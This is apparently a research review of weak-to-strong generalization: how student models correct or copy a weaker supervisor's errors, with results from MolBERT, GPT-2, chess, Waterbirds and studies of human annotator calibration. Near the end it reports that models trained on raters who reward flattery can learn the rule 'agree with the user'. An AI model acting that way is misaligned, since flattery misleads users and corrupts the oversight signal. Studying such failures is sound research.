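Charikar and colleagues first tested their theorem on artificial data. A random neural network provided the true representation, and each of 100 tasks was a different linear function of it. A two-layer network supervised an eight-layer student, and they trained only the final linear layer of each network on the tasks. In their plots, the student's gain almost equals the misfit.

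In one version, the student had the true representation, so the theorem's assumptions held by construction and, for linear functions, the gain had to equal the misfit apart from sampling error. The other versions are more informative because the student's representation was only approximately right, yet the gain still closely matched the misfit. The match also held when the linear layer's output passed through a nonlinear function, which makes the student's class non-convex.

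A further simulation shows that size alone doesn't determine which model should be the student. When pretraining data were scarce, the two-layer network learned a better representation than the eight-layer one. The eight-layer student's accuracy then fell by about the amount of the misfit.

The real data concern physical properties of molecules. The student was MolBERT, a transformer pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were much smaller versions with far less pretraining. The results below are for Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Hidden size is the number of values in a model's internal representation, and the errors are mean squared errors.

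| Supervisor's hidden size | Supervisor error minus misfit | Student error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

Under Theorem 1, the student's error is at most the number in the second column. The actual error is higher in every row, so the theorem's ideal assumptions don't hold here. The extra terms in Theorem 2, which cover limited data and a true function outside the student's class, have to account for the excess.

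If the true function lies outside the student's class, part of what the student dropped may have been correct. By Li and Cai's formula, the excess is twice the average product of the true value and the dropped part. The excess tends to be larger for larger supervisors, perhaps because they have learned more correct information that the student can't represent. This effect can't be separated from that of limited data using the table.

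The extra terms were much larger on the other two datasets. On ESOL, a water solubility dataset, the largest supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while the student's error was 1.39. On FreeSolv, the lowest value of this difference was −0.16, and that student's error was 5.00. FreeSolv has about 640 molecules, fewer than the 768 numbers in MolBERT's representation, so the last layer can fit the training labels almost exactly.

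The student with the lowest value in the second column was the best one on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, that student had an error of 5.00, while another had 3.84. Choosing a student this way also requires knowing the supervisor's true error, and the labels needed to measure it could be used to test the students instead.

### Misfit in language models

Charikar and colleagues found largely the same relation between gain and misfit when small language models supervised larger ones in scoring school essays and French reviews of public services. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the test to classification. They used the smallest GPT-2 model to supervise three larger ones on four language tasks, including science questions and product reviews, and trained only the final layer of each larger model.

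On all four tasks, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss on the true labels, and every student had a lower loss than its supervisor. Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested whether the gain fell short of the misfit because the students couldn't represent the true labels. They replaced those labels with the predictions of the best student trained on them, which the student class can represent by definition, and the gain came much closer to the misfit. This suggests that much of the discrepancy on real tasks arises because the student can't represent the true labels, though the substitute labels are easier for the student by design.

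All these tests average misfit over a whole test set, so they can't show whether a student became worse on the inputs where its supervisor was reliable, as happened with the house prices.

A limited search found no measurement of expansion from 2025 or 2026, and none of misfit on language models from 2026. The overlap-density experiments on 19 language tasks are related, but they didn't measure c. For language models, the evidence on expansion therefore comes mainly from one rule, one dataset and one kind of embedding, and the classification evidence on misfit comes from GPT-2, a family of models from 2019.

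## Experiments with concentrated errors and selected labels

Some experiments change which inputs the supervisor gets wrong while holding its accuracy fixed, and others train the student on only some of the labels. Both address uneven competence more directly than the measurements of expansion and misfit, which did not control where the supervisors' errors fell.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

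Burns and colleagues took the true labels of each language dataset and flipped enough of them to match the accuracy of a weak model. They chose which labels to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest inputs
- on the shortest inputs
- on the inputs where the ceiling model was least confident
- on the inputs where the ceiling model was most confidently correct

All these sets of labels were equally accurate, but the students trained on them performed very differently. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the task without learning the flips. With a weak model's real errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. When the flips fell on the longest inputs, students began copying them much sooner.

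A supervisor that is wrong on every long text resembles the uneven supervisor that was wrong on two whole topics. Paraphrases of a long text are usually long too, so most of the wrong labels have no correctly labelled neighbours, and expansion theories predict that the student will correct few of them. Misfit theories predict the same, since a language model can represent the length of a text and easily learn the rule "correct unless the text is long". The result fits both families, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

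*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares scattered and coherent errors in small language models. The training data contain equal amounts of correct and false answers. In one version, all the false answers follow a single false rule, while in others they are divided among several. The table gives results for a model with 3.5 million parameters.

| Number of false rules | How often the model prefers the correct answer to a false one | Share of probability on the correct answer, against all false ones |
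|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% |
| 5 | 86% | 42% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

With one false rule, the model gives the correct answer no more probability than the false one. With ten, it gives the correct answer more probability than any particular false one, but mostly because each false rule accounts for only about 5% of the data and the truth for 50%. The total probability on the correct answer doesn't rise. A larger model trained on random errors does somewhat better, with 59% of the probability on the correct answer. So the model learns errors that all point the same way as readily as it learns the truth, as the majority argument behind expansion theories would suggest. These models are tiny, though, and a large pretrained student may start out strongly favoring the truth.

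### Errors that the student already makes

The effect of a wrong label may also depend on what the student would have answered without it. *SIMIT* (2026), which presents a self-improvement method for vision-language models, measures the training signal's error rate separately on questions the model already gets right and on those it gets wrong. It argues that errors concentrated on the questions the model gets wrong reinforce those failures, whereas random errors do not.

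*ErrOPD* (2026) provides some evidence from on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and learns from a teacher's judgement of them. In one experiment, the teacher tended to end lists one item too early. Qwen3 students that already made this mistake in at least 0.11% of their samples came to make it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps. A student that didn't already make the mistake did not learn it. The initial rate needed for the mistake to spread was between 0.05% and 0.11% for this model and somewhat higher for another.

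A student could learn the teacher's mistake even if it didn't make that mistake before training. One student often ran past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training corrected the overrun but also taught the student to stop early, because both habits depend on the same parameters. A teacher without the error corrected the overrun just as well and passed on nothing harmful.

Ordinary weak-to-strong training offers less of this protection because the student trains directly on the supervisor's label, even if it would never have given that answer itself.

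### Larger students copy fewer errors

One way to measure copying is to count how often the student and the supervisor agree on new inputs. If the supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the student models in those cases were copying some errors.

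Larger students agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did on language tasks, chess puzzles and ChatGPT's reward-model data. On the language tasks, the difference was especially clear where the supervisor was wrong.

This result counts against a simple reading of misfit theory, which predicts that a more expressive student will copy the supervisor more closely. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on limited data doesn't find the closest fit to the supervisor. The students trained on the language tasks for at most two passes through the data, and a large pretrained model may learn the true pattern long before it learns to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Expansion theory is compatible with the result if larger models treat similar inputs more consistently, but the experiments didn't measure this.

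In chess, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but they recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, so lower agreement isn't always an improvement. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can reject the supervisor's wrong move and choose another wrong one. Disagreement can also mean that the student has rejected a correct answer from the supervisor, as in Li and Cai's formula.

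Burns and colleagues reduced copying further with an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer. For their largest students, the student's answer eventually gets a weight of 75%. Suppose the supervisor gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, but the student's own answer is negative. The target becomes

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225,

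so training now pushes the student towards "negative". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the fall in agreement came mainly from inputs where the supervisor was wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the true labels better than the labels it had trained on.

The confidence loss depends on the student's early answers being good. If every label in a topic is wrong, the loss could preserve a student's correct answers, but it would equally reinforce wrong ones. It also did little when every prompt contained the supervisor's label, which made copying trivial. The average PGR in that case was only about 0.05.

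### Training on easy chess puzzles

A supervisor that can label only easy cases correctly could leave the rest unlabeled. Burns and colleagues simulated an ideal version of this by giving students correct labels for easy chess puzzles and none for hard ones. Each puzzle has an Elo rating, which rises when people fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. The team capped the training puzzles at various ratings from 800 to 1300 and tested the students on puzzles of every difficulty.

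On average, the students did better than the same models without fine-tuning (the zero-shot baseline), even when trained only on puzzles rated 800 or below. The improvement extended somewhat beyond the training range, often to ratings of 1500 or more for students trained on puzzles up to 900 or 1200. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the students did about the same as the baseline or slightly worse.

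One would expect this pattern if labels spread to similar inputs and puzzles of similar difficulty are often similar. In the terms of Lang and colleagues' theorem for uncovered inputs, the hardest puzzles may have few labelled neighbours, but nobody measured this. The ratings are also an imperfect guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model, because they reflect how people cope with the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first move.

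Burns and colleagues ran a similar test on language tasks. They defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right, then trained students on examples up to different difficulty limits, keeping the number of examples the same. All the labels were correct, yet students generally did better when the training data included harder examples, though large models trained on easy examples still often performed well. Coverage therefore matters even when every label is correct, so the loss of coverage from abstention is a drawback to weigh against its benefits.

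In a third test, GPT-4 estimated the difficulty of each example. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did very well on the harder ones. The rankings may have been noisy, though, which would have put some hard examples in the easy group.

### Groups that the supervisor rarely saw

Supervisors can also be less accurate on some kinds of input because those inputs are rare in their training data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, using images in which the background usually goes with the label. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The 5% of images that show a bird against the other background form the minority group. A supervisor trained on this dataset can do well on the majority by relying on the background, but doing so causes errors on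 the minority.

Let s be the minority group's share of the supervisor's training data, and u its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student. The test data contain both groups in equal proportions.

Liu and colleagues first analyse linear regression. If the student and the supervisor represent the groups in unrelated ways and there are plenty of pseudolabels, the part of the error due to the imbalance is proportional to (½ − s)² for the supervisor and (u − s)² for the student.

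| Minority share in the supervisor's training data (s) | Minority share in the unlabelled data (u) | Supervisor's error from imbalance | Student's error from imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The unit of error depends on how far apart the groups are. The formula makes sense because a regression is most precise near the average of its training data. This student can't represent the group feature that the supervisor uses, so it learns what the supervisor predicts for the average mix of groups in the unlabelled data. Those predictions are most precise when that mix matches the one in the supervisor's training data.

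Balancing the unlabelled data can therefore make the student worse if the supervisor learned from unbalanced data. When the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the best value of u can move away from s.

Liu and colleagues formed ten pairs from five pretrained image models and trained only the final layer of each model. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ (faces, where age correlates with gender), BG-COCO (cats indoors and dogs outdoors) and ImageNet-9 (objects with typical backgrounds). They kept each supervisor fixed and raised the minority's share of the unlabelled data. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the direction the theory predicts for average accuracy.

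| Supervisor's training data | Predicted effect on the student | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BG-COCO | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Better | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Unbalanced | Worse | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The prediction held in 36 of 40 cases with balanced supervisors and 32 of 40 with unbalanced ones. For accuracy on the student's worst group, it held in 29 of 30 and 22 of 30 cases respectively, excluding ImageNet-9, which has no clearly defined worst group. So with an unbalanced supervisor, seeing more of the minority group usually lowered the student's accuracy on its worst group.

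More minority images helped when the supervisor had learned to handle them and usually hurt when it hadn't, which fits the deduction that leaving inputs unlabeled can be better than labeling them wrongly. But the theory concerns a milder problem than a fixed blind spot, because it assumes that the supervisor could represent the truth perfectly and errs only because its training data are few and noisy. More training data would correct such errors, whereas a doctor with a firm misconception would need to learn something new.

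Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. After the usual training, they retrain the student on the examples where the student itself is most confident. They use a loss that limits the penalty for rejecting a label:

(1 − p<sup>k</sup>) / k,

where p is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label and k is between 0 and 1. If p is 1%, the ordinary cross-entropy penalty is 4.6, but with k = 0.7 this one is only about 1.4. The student is then under less pressure to accept labels that it finds very implausible.

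This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds with an unbalanced supervisor and balanced unlabelled data, accuracy on the worst group rose by an average of 32% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. The student improved on this group even though the examples it was most confident about, and was mostly retrained on, came almost entirely from the majority group. Nearly all of those examples had correct labels. Choosing examples mattered more in this setting than the new loss. Retraining on all examples instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4.

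### Keeping only confident labels

If supervisors know when they are likely to be wrong, the simplest remedy is to discard the labels they are unsure about. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very bad, for example 60% accurate, but stopped helping once their accuracy reached about 70% to 80%. The supervisors' confidence was typically a good guide to their accuracy, so the filter presumably removed wrong labels, but it must also have done some harm that offset this benefit.

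Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used mathematics problems to test whether keeping only confident labels can hurt the student. Their supervisor answered each problem ten times, and they measured its confidence by the share of answers that agreed. As they raised the minimum confidence for keeping a label, the remaining labels became steadily more accurate. The student improved at first but then got worse.

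Strict filtering had lowered the average difficulty of the training problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Smaller topics shrank the most, with counting and probability dropping from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues use Lang and colleagues' terms to interpret this, saying that filtering helps pseudolabel correction but can harm coverage expansion.

Their solution has two stages. The student first trains on the confident labels. It then answers the discarded problems, and its consistent answers are added to the training data. A fresh copy of the original strong model then trains on both sets. The table shows the PGR.

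| Models and test | All labels | Confident labels only | With the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Deepseek, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Some of these gains are smaller than they look. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is only about 5.6 percentage points, so raising the share of the gap recovered from 0.07 to 0.99 is a gain of about five points. The second-stage figures are also the best over several thresholds. The second stage enlarges the training set as well as restoring harder problems, so the improvement may not come from difficulty alone.

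Filtering helped far more here than in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, probably in part because the filter was very strict, keeping only 5% to 20% of the data. The tasks also differ. Two wrong solutions to a mathematics problem often give different numbers, so ten matching answers are good evidence of correctness, whereas in a task with two labels all wrong answers match.

When the supervisor's competence is uneven, how well filtering works depends largely on whether the supervisor is less confident where it is wrong. If it is unsure about topics 9 and 10, a filter can turn its false labels into abstentions. If it has a firm misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the filter will keep that answer. In the second stage, a student that has absorbed the misconception can also confidently apply it to the discarded problems.

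### Learning when to trust the supervisor

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use the supervisor's internal representations instead of relying on the confidence of its output. They train a small neural network to predict whether an answer is correct from the supervisor's representation at the end of that answer. Training this network requires true labels, but these can come from a different dataset than the one used to train the student. They then keep the answers with the highest predicted chance of being correct.

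The table compares ways of choosing the same number of training examples. All figures are percentages of correct answers on the test.

| Task and student | Before training | Supervisor's labels, random inputs | Supervisor's labels, most confident | Supervisor's labels, most trusted | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
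| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Plain confidence helped little in multiple choice, where its results differed from those of random selection by at most 0.4 points for all eight students. Learned trust often came close to true labels and sometimes did better, but it fell far short of them for the OLMo2 student in chess.

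The chess result with random inputs is also surprising. The Qwen3 supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, so most of its labels were presumably wrong, yet its largest student solved 38.1%. Theorems that require a local error rate below one half can't explain this. Cai and colleagues require only that the correct label be more common than any other, which might sometimes hold if the wrong moves are scattered. A simpler explanation is that the student already had considerable chess ability and mainly had to learn how to give its answers. All the models scored zero before training, and even true labels raised this student only to 39.9%.

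Fewer wrong labels explain only part of the benefit of learned trust. For the largest chess student, replacing the supervisor's labels with true labels on random puzzles raised accuracy from 38.1% to 39.9%. Training on true labels for the trusted puzzles raised it to 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles mattered more than the correctness of the labels. Keeping the supervisor's own moves on the trusted puzzles gave 44.1%. About 5% of these moves differed from the official solution, but according to the chess program Stockfish, 66% of those still led to a winning mate.

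The trusted puzzles were easier than average, which might have explained their advantage. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by selecting random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty.

| Student | Random puzzles | Random puzzles, matched for difficulty | Trusted puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
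| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the gain for the smallest of these students, but for none of it for the two largest. They made the larger students slightly worse, which is consistent with Shi and colleagues' warning about losing hard examples. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the trusted examples pull the student's predictions in more similar directions during training. This may partly explain the gain, but it doesn't show what the selected puzzles have in common.

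The method's main weakness is that trust doesn't transfer well between types of task. A network trained on one multiple-choice test worked on others, but its performance fell when the format changed, for instance to chess. A supervisor's reliability in a new field might be just as hard to predict.

With some true labels from the target task, one can choose a threshold that limits the share of wrong labels. If n labels above the threshold have an observed error rate r, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is at most

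r + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

With 500 labels and 95% confidence, the second term is 5.5 percentage points, so an observed rate of 4.5% is enough to guarantee a true rate of at most 10%. This holds for a threshold chosen in advance, and trying many thresholds requires a correction. In one test with a limit of 10%, the procedure kept 16% of the labels.

Such a guarantee again covers only the average error rate. If 5% of the kept labels are wrong, they could include every kept label in a topic that makes up 5% of the training data. A developer who suspects uneven competence would need enough true labels in each topic to check its error rate separately.

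### When training for consistency didn't help

Expansion theory suggests another remedy, which is to train the student to treat similar inputs alike. Burns and colleagues tried this on some of their language datasets. They had the strong student models rephrase the inputs and added a loss that penalized the students for answering the original and rephrased versions differently. They found no improvement.

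This is the hardest result to reconcile with expansion theory, especially since consistency training helped in all six of Wei and colleagues' image tasks. There are at least three possible replies.

The loss may have linked the wrong inputs, since the student can correct a wrong label only if the input has a correctly labelled neighbour. If a wrongly labelled question is linked only to an unlabelled rephrasing of itself, the student can be consistent by giving the wrong answer to both. Labelling the rephrasing may not help, since a language model supervisor will often make the same mistake on it. In Lang and colleagues' film-review test, an ordinary paraphrase usually wouldn't have changed the rule's label.

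Large pretrained students may also have been consistent already. If so, Lang and colleagues' theorem would still hold, but the added loss could have improved little. Wei and colleagues' image models may have had more room to improve.

The third reply, a practical one, is that Burns and colleagues describe these trials as preliminary and say they didn't fully tune the methods. Some rephrasings may also have changed the meaning, in which case the loss would have trained the student to ignore differences that matter.

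The first reply seems the strongest because it follows from the theory itself, but it makes the theory less useful in practice. If one can attribute every failure to low expansion, and nobody measures expansion, the theory rules out very little. A better test would measure how often the supervisor's label changes between rephrasings, and how consistent the student is with and without the added loss. If many wrongly labelled inputs had correctly labelled rephrasings, and the loss made the student more consistent but not more accurate, that would be evidence against the explanation.

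### Supervisors with different specialities

A limited search found no 2026 experiment in which a student learns from one supervisor known to be good in some domains and poor in others. The closest is *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), which trains a Qwen3-8B student with four smaller supervisors, each a version of Qwen3-4B specialized for a different reasoning task. The paper's method gave the best results on all four tasks. With a competing method, learning several tasks together seemed to cause interference, and the student did worse than its specialist supervisor on one task.

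However, each supervisor labelled only its own task, so the student never received labels from a supervisor working outside its speciality. This is a desirable way to use uneven supervisors, but it requires knowing which supervisor to use for each task.

An experiment with the same four specialists could directly test whether a student's errors persist in whole domains, and whether abstention prevents this. One student would train on a single specialist's labels for all four tasks. A second would train on labels from a supervisor with the same average accuracy, but whose errors are spread evenly across the tasks. A third would receive the specialist's labels only for the specialist's own task, with the specialist abstaining on the other three. Each student's accuracy would then be measured separately on each task.

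## Studies of where human judges are right

How far the theories apply to a human supervisor depends on whether the person's errors cluster in certain subjects, whether the person knows where those errors are, and whether a student model could predict them from the input. Most of the evidence comes from research done for other purposes, such as medical training and data labelling.

### Errors by subject and difficulty

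GPQA is a 2023 test of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions, which specialists in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

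Random guessing would score 25%, so if the non-experts guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answers to only about 12% of the questions. Two thirds of their labels would be wrong, well above the limit of one half in Lang and colleagues' theorem for covered inputs. But the question writers aimed for questions that outsiders would fail, so GPQA shows that such gaps exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

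People can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by looking things up. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, they got 55% right, barely better than guessing. In a second study with similar questions, ten people who could search the web but had no AI help averaged 73%, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%.

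People's self-reported expertise may not show what they are good at. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't and 80.8% for local students with relevant training. The paper suggests that the recruitment platform may not have made clear what it meant by expertise. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) reports average accuracies from about 52% on essay scoring to 84% on reading comprehension, and its professionally trained language assessors did worse than expected.

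Differences that seem to come from the subject of a text can also come from who labelled it. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), agreement between annotators at first seemed to depend on the subject, but it also depended on which students had labelled the text.

Errors also cluster within classes. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to label two standard collections of small photographs. Individual workers mislabelled about 18% of images in the collection with 10 classes and 40% in the one with 100. The team then used a neural network to sort the images of each true class into five groups of similar images. In the 10-class collection, the workers' errors differed between these groups far more than chance could explain.

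When workers sorted pictures into 100 classes, they mostly confused things that look alike. They gave about 20% of the snakes and worms each other's label. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A student that gave every picture of a shrew the same label would therefore fit the workers' labels best by choosing that wrong label.

How often human judges are right also depends on how ambiguous the item is. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* analyses four annotators' judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. Its estimates imply that a typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. Part of this difference results from the method, because the paper identifies ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.

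### Whether people know where they are wrong

People who don't recognize a gap in their knowledge will supply wrong labels where they could have abstained. In *Integrating climate change and health topics into the medical curriculum*, a survey of medical students in Heidelberg, students mostly recognized their gaps. They judged 68% of statements about climate change correctly, but only 17% of those about climate-friendly healthcare. About 8% of all responses were wrong on each topic, because students chose "do not know" much more often on healthcare. Still, when they did give an answer, about a third were wrong on healthcare, compared with about a tenth on climate change.

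Confidence can also be informative when people rarely abstain. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* surveyed trainee anaesthetists, who were right on 90.8% of the answers they were confident about and 63.3% of the rest. Keeping only the confident answers would remove about 70% of the wrong labels and 28% of the correct ones. But the trainees answered "I do not know" only 4.4% of the time, and half of them were confidently wrong at least once. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of melanoma detection, high-confidence judgements were right 76% to 80% of the time, regardless of the participants' experience.

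Confidence matches accuracy least well on hard cases. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* compares easy and difficult diagnoses, and *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* gives results for seven cases. The table shows the interns' averages and the dental cases with the highest and lowest accuracy.

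| Cases | Accuracy | Average confidence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Medical interns, easy | 65% | 6.3 |
| Medical interns, difficult | 40% | 5.4 |
| Dentists and students, most accurate case | 70% | 7.2 |
| Dentists and students, least accurate case | 35% | 6.3 |

Confidence fell in both studies, but by much less than accuracy. The dentists and students were slightly more confident about their least accurate case than about one that more than half of them got right. Among the interns, confidence explained 18% of the variation in accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback improved the match between confidence and accuracy on easy cases but not on difficult ones.

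*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* suggests that one reason is that judging one's own diagnosis takes the same knowledge as making it. The paper also cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which doctors became more overconfident as cases got harder.

The same weakness appears across topics. In *Navigating the COVID-19 infodemic*, people were better at telling true statements from false ones about COVID-19 than about general science, but they were almost equally confident in both. The difference in performance is equivalent to about 80% correct on COVID-19 and 70% on general science for someone with no bias towards either answer.

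People are even worse at judging whether they are right when questions are misleading. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* studied reasoning problems, some of which suggest an intuitive but wrong answer. People who got these problems wrong were as confident as people who got general-knowledge questions right. More studying doesn't always help people recognize their errors. In *Changes in Students' Understanding of and Visual Attention on Digitally Represented Graphs*, physics and economics students at first judged about half of their wrong solutions to be correct, and later more than 60%.

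The way a question is asked also affects how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) notes that people show little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a great deal when they must give numerical ranges. It also cites evidence that an "unsure" option helps identify difficult items. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that annotators' confidence is usually reliable, except that unskilled annotators tend to overestimate themselves.

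Filtering by confidence would therefore probably catch fewer mistakes in the fields a person knows least. The remaining labels could then be more accurate on average, but with their errors more concentrated in those fields.

Asking people to check their work later may not solve this. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, annotators reviewed their own labels and explanations after two months. The paper estimates that a typical annotator rejected about 8% of them on clear items and only 6% on ambiguous ones, even though disagreement with the consensus was much more common on the ambiguous items. The paper interprets this as a sign that people found their own readings of ambiguous items coherent, and some of those readings may have been legitimate.

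### Whether a student could predict the errors

A student can repeat a supervisor's mistake on new inputs only if something in the input predicts the mistake. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, argue that training favours fitting systematic errors. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, so a pretrained model may ignore scattered errors if the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation of the labels. But if raters consistently reward flattery, for example, the model can greatly reduce its training loss by learning the simple rule "agree with the user".

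Recchia and colleagues' studies suggest one such rule for human judges. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with help from a language model. The model was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. When the model was wrong, they answered correctly in only 72 of 192 cases.

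These figures imply that people's final answers matched the AI's on about 77% of questions. Only 71% of their answers were correct, so the rule "the AI is right" fits their labels better than the truth does. A student that could predict the AI's answers would therefore do better in training by learning this rule than by learning the correct answers.

In the second study, 106 people saw an AI's written answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, including among participants who earned a bonus for being right. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as that of the ten people who searched without AI help. The two groups' labels could still differ greatly as training data, because the assisted group's errors probably followed the AI's more closely, which would make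 them easier for a student model to copy. The study doesn't report how much the two sets of errors overlapped.

The order and form in which people receive information may weaken this effect. In the first study, some participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the model. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, although their overall improvement was not significantly larger.

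Wei, Zhu and colleagues provide a more direct test because they trained students on the workers' labels. For comparison, they also made artificial labels with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but placed the errors at random within each class. The students were ResNet-34 networks, which are small by today's standards. The accuracies for artificial errors were calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

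| Human labels | Accuracy of the labels | Student trained on human labels | Student trained on artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, one worker per image | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| 10 classes, majority of three workers | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| 10 classes, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 59.8% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| 100 classes, one worker per image | 59.8% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

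A student trained on true labels reached 92.9% accuracy with 10 classes, which gives a PGR of about 0.22 for human errors and 0.81 for artificial ones in the first row. These values are approximate because the labels' accuracy was measured on the training images and the students' on the test images. The two kinds of error have the same average rate and the same mix of classes, so the difference must come from which images within each class are mislabeled.

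The student could often detect these errors with a better training method. DivideMix, which discards labels that look wrong but still trains on the images, reached 95.2% with the labels in the first row, almost matching its 95.4% with true labels. With 100 classes, it reached 71.1%, compared with 76.9% with true labels. Human errors are harder than random ones for ordinary training, but a student can recover from many of them if enough of the labels around them are correct.

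Other studies also found that real errors are easier to fit. *AlleNoise* (2024) found that text classifiers hardly memorized simple artificial errors and memorized only 2% to 8% of more realistic ones, but memorized far more of the real errors in its dataset. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024), however, measured how much a network's prediction of a label depends on having that example in its training data. This dependence was low for a smaller share of the wrong human labels than of the wrong artificial ones. Networks may therefore fit human errors partly by memorizing them individually, without learning a rule that applies to new images.

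The predictors of annotator error are not always obvious. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that sentence length and the overlap in wording between the two sentences barely predicted where annotators erred. Ambiguity did predict these errors, and a large language model may recognize it, but the paper didn't test this.

### Describing the evaluator to the student

Harris and colleagues propose to make systematic errors less harmful by telling the student about them. They include a description of the evaluator in each training example. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt instead, hoping that the student has learned to adapt to the description.

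The researchers tested the method on two small tasks with artificial feedback. In one, they trained a Llama model on politically slanted answers, each paired with a description of its slant. When they asked the model for unbiased answers, 64.8% were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary training and 49.4% when the descriptions were shuffled. The original model had scored 82.0%, so the method prevented only part of the decline.

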